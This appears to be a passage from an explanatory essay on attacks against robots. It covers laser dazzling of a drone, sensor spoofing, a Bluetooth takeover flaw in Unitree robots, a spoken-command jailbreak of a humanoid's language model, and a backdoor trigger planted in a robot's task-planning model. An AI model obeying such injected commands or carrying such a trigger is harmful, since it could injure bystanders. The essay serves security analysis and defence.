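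Nextgov's *How Chilean Protesters Took Down a Drone With Standard Laser Pointers* (2019) describes the video less dramatically, saying that the drone falters, almost escapes and then comes down slowly. Christopher Williams, the head of a counter-drone company, told Nextgov that the lasers could have blinded the camera the pilot was using to steer, or disturbed the infrared sensors the drone uses for landing. *Chile: Protesters appear to bring down a drone with laser pointers* raises a third possibility, that the operator still had control of the drone and decided to land it.

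This was a physical-input attack on the robot's own control if the lasers disturbed its landing sensors. They may instead have blinded the pilot's camera, in which case a person moved the drone, either by mistake or as a sensible response. The War Zone's *Chilean protestors down drone by dazzling it with dozens of laser pointers* compares the protesters' method to military dazzlers, which blind a target's optical sensors. None of these accounts includes data from the drone.

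Still, the incident qualifies the usual claim that a moving target is hard to hit. One person may struggle to keep a beam on a small lens, but in a crowd of dozens, no single person has to. The crowd also needed no knowledge of the drone. Futurism reports that Williams doubted laser pointers would become a common countermeasure, because better technologies exist. He sells one of those technologies, which a crowd is unlikely to own.

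There appear to be no public reports of anyone maliciously using sound against a deployed robot's gyroscope, or an adversarial patch against a deployed VLA model. This is weaker evidence than it seems that no such attacks have happened, because a robot may not record what an investigator would need to detect one. If its log contains only the estimated tilt, a false oscillation at 1 Hz looks like real rocking. A microphone recording sampled 16,000 times a second can't represent an attack tone at 27,000 Hz. A patch would show up in the camera images, but investigators would find it only if the robot had saved those images and they knew what to look for.

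Owners might therefore mistake an attack for a malfunction. Qiao (2025), in *Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn*, mentions an out-of-control robot that injured a worker's foot and a four-legged robot that slammed into children at a Beijing conference. The article gives no cause for either accident and does not describe them as attacks. Ordinary faults are much likelier, but without suitable records it would be hard to rule out an attack.

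### Taking over the software instead

On 20 September 2025, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw that gave an attacker complete control of Unitree's Go2 and B2 four-legged robots and its G1 and H1 humanoids. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) calls it the first major public exploit of a commercial humanoid, as far as the magazine knew.

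During setup, the robots receive a Wi-Fi network's name and password over Bluetooth. They all shared the same encryption keys, so anyone with the keys could communicate with any of them. The software also failed to check what it received, so an attacker within Bluetooth range could send commands in place of the network details, and the robot would run them with full privileges. An infected robot could search for others nearby and infect them.

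Makris and Finisterre contacted Unitree in May and went public after it stopped replying in July. On 29 September, the company said it had completed most of the fixes and would send them out soon. By then, according to Makris, police in Nottinghamshire, England, had begun testing a Go2.

Researchers from the security company Darknavy later demonstrated other ways to take control of robots at GEEKCon, a security event in Shanghai. They hijacked a humanoid robot with a spoken command. It struck a mannequin on stage, according to Libero's *I robot AI possono essere hackerati e spinti ad attaccare l'uomo*. The hijacked robot also used short-range radio to infect another robot that was offline, according to OODA Loop's *Single voice command exposes humanoid robots to hijacking and cascading attacks*.

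In a separate demonstration for a journalist, a Darknavy researcher took control of a Unitree humanoid in about a minute and made it rush at her, swinging its fist. Qiao reports that the team needed an hour to take control of a four-legged Deep Robotics robot.

The spoken command resembles a sensor attack because it arrives as sound, but the microphone recorded it correctly and the weakness was in the language model that interpreted the words. According to Qu, Xu and Xiao's talk *Skynet Starter Kit*, one spoken or typed sentence could get past the model's restrictions and then run programs with full privileges. Combined with a flaw in Unitree's cloud service, this gave the researchers control of any of the company's robots connected to the internet.

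An attack demonstrated in a laboratory in 2026 would need more preparation, because the attacker would first have to get an altered language model onto the robot. Popular Science's *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers* describes how researchers at Binghamton University planted a hidden trigger in the model that planned a robot's tasks. When they added the trigger to a request to cut an apple, the robot attacked a fake hand with a plastic knife.

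### Which problem to fix first

The argument for giving sensor attacks a low priority is that an attacker can either spend weeks studying a robot's gyroscope to get crude control from a few metres away, or exploit a software flaw and command every motor. Zikai Xu, one of the researchers behind *Skynet Starter Kit*, told Qiao that attackers often break in through the weakest link. For the Unitree robots in 2025, that link was the software. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues nevertheless consider the G1's security the most mature they have seen in a commercial robot, which suggests that other manufacturers have at least as much to fix.

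But software flaws may become harder to find. A robotics engineer quoted by Qiao said that about 80% of Unitree's four-legged robots in the previous year had gone to research, education and consumers. The company often shipped them with remote login and direct motor control switched on because developers find these features convenient. Makers of mature products such as cars usually turn them off. Unitree also set up a security department in the second half of 2025. As manufacturers close these routes, physical attacks will become more attractive, and far more people will be able to get close to robots as they work in streets and shops.

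Which weakness is easiest to exploit also depends on the attacker. The protesters in Santiago wanted to bring down one drone and had laser pointers, so exploiting a Bluetooth flaw would have been harder for them than using the lasers.

A manufacturer with limited time should still repair a software flaw like Unitree's first, because it gives an attacker more control over more robots. But the manufacturer can't put off protecting the sensors until all the software is secure. It can send a software fix to robots it has already sold, but it has to choose a shielded gyroscope or a second kind of depth sensor before the robot leaves the factory.
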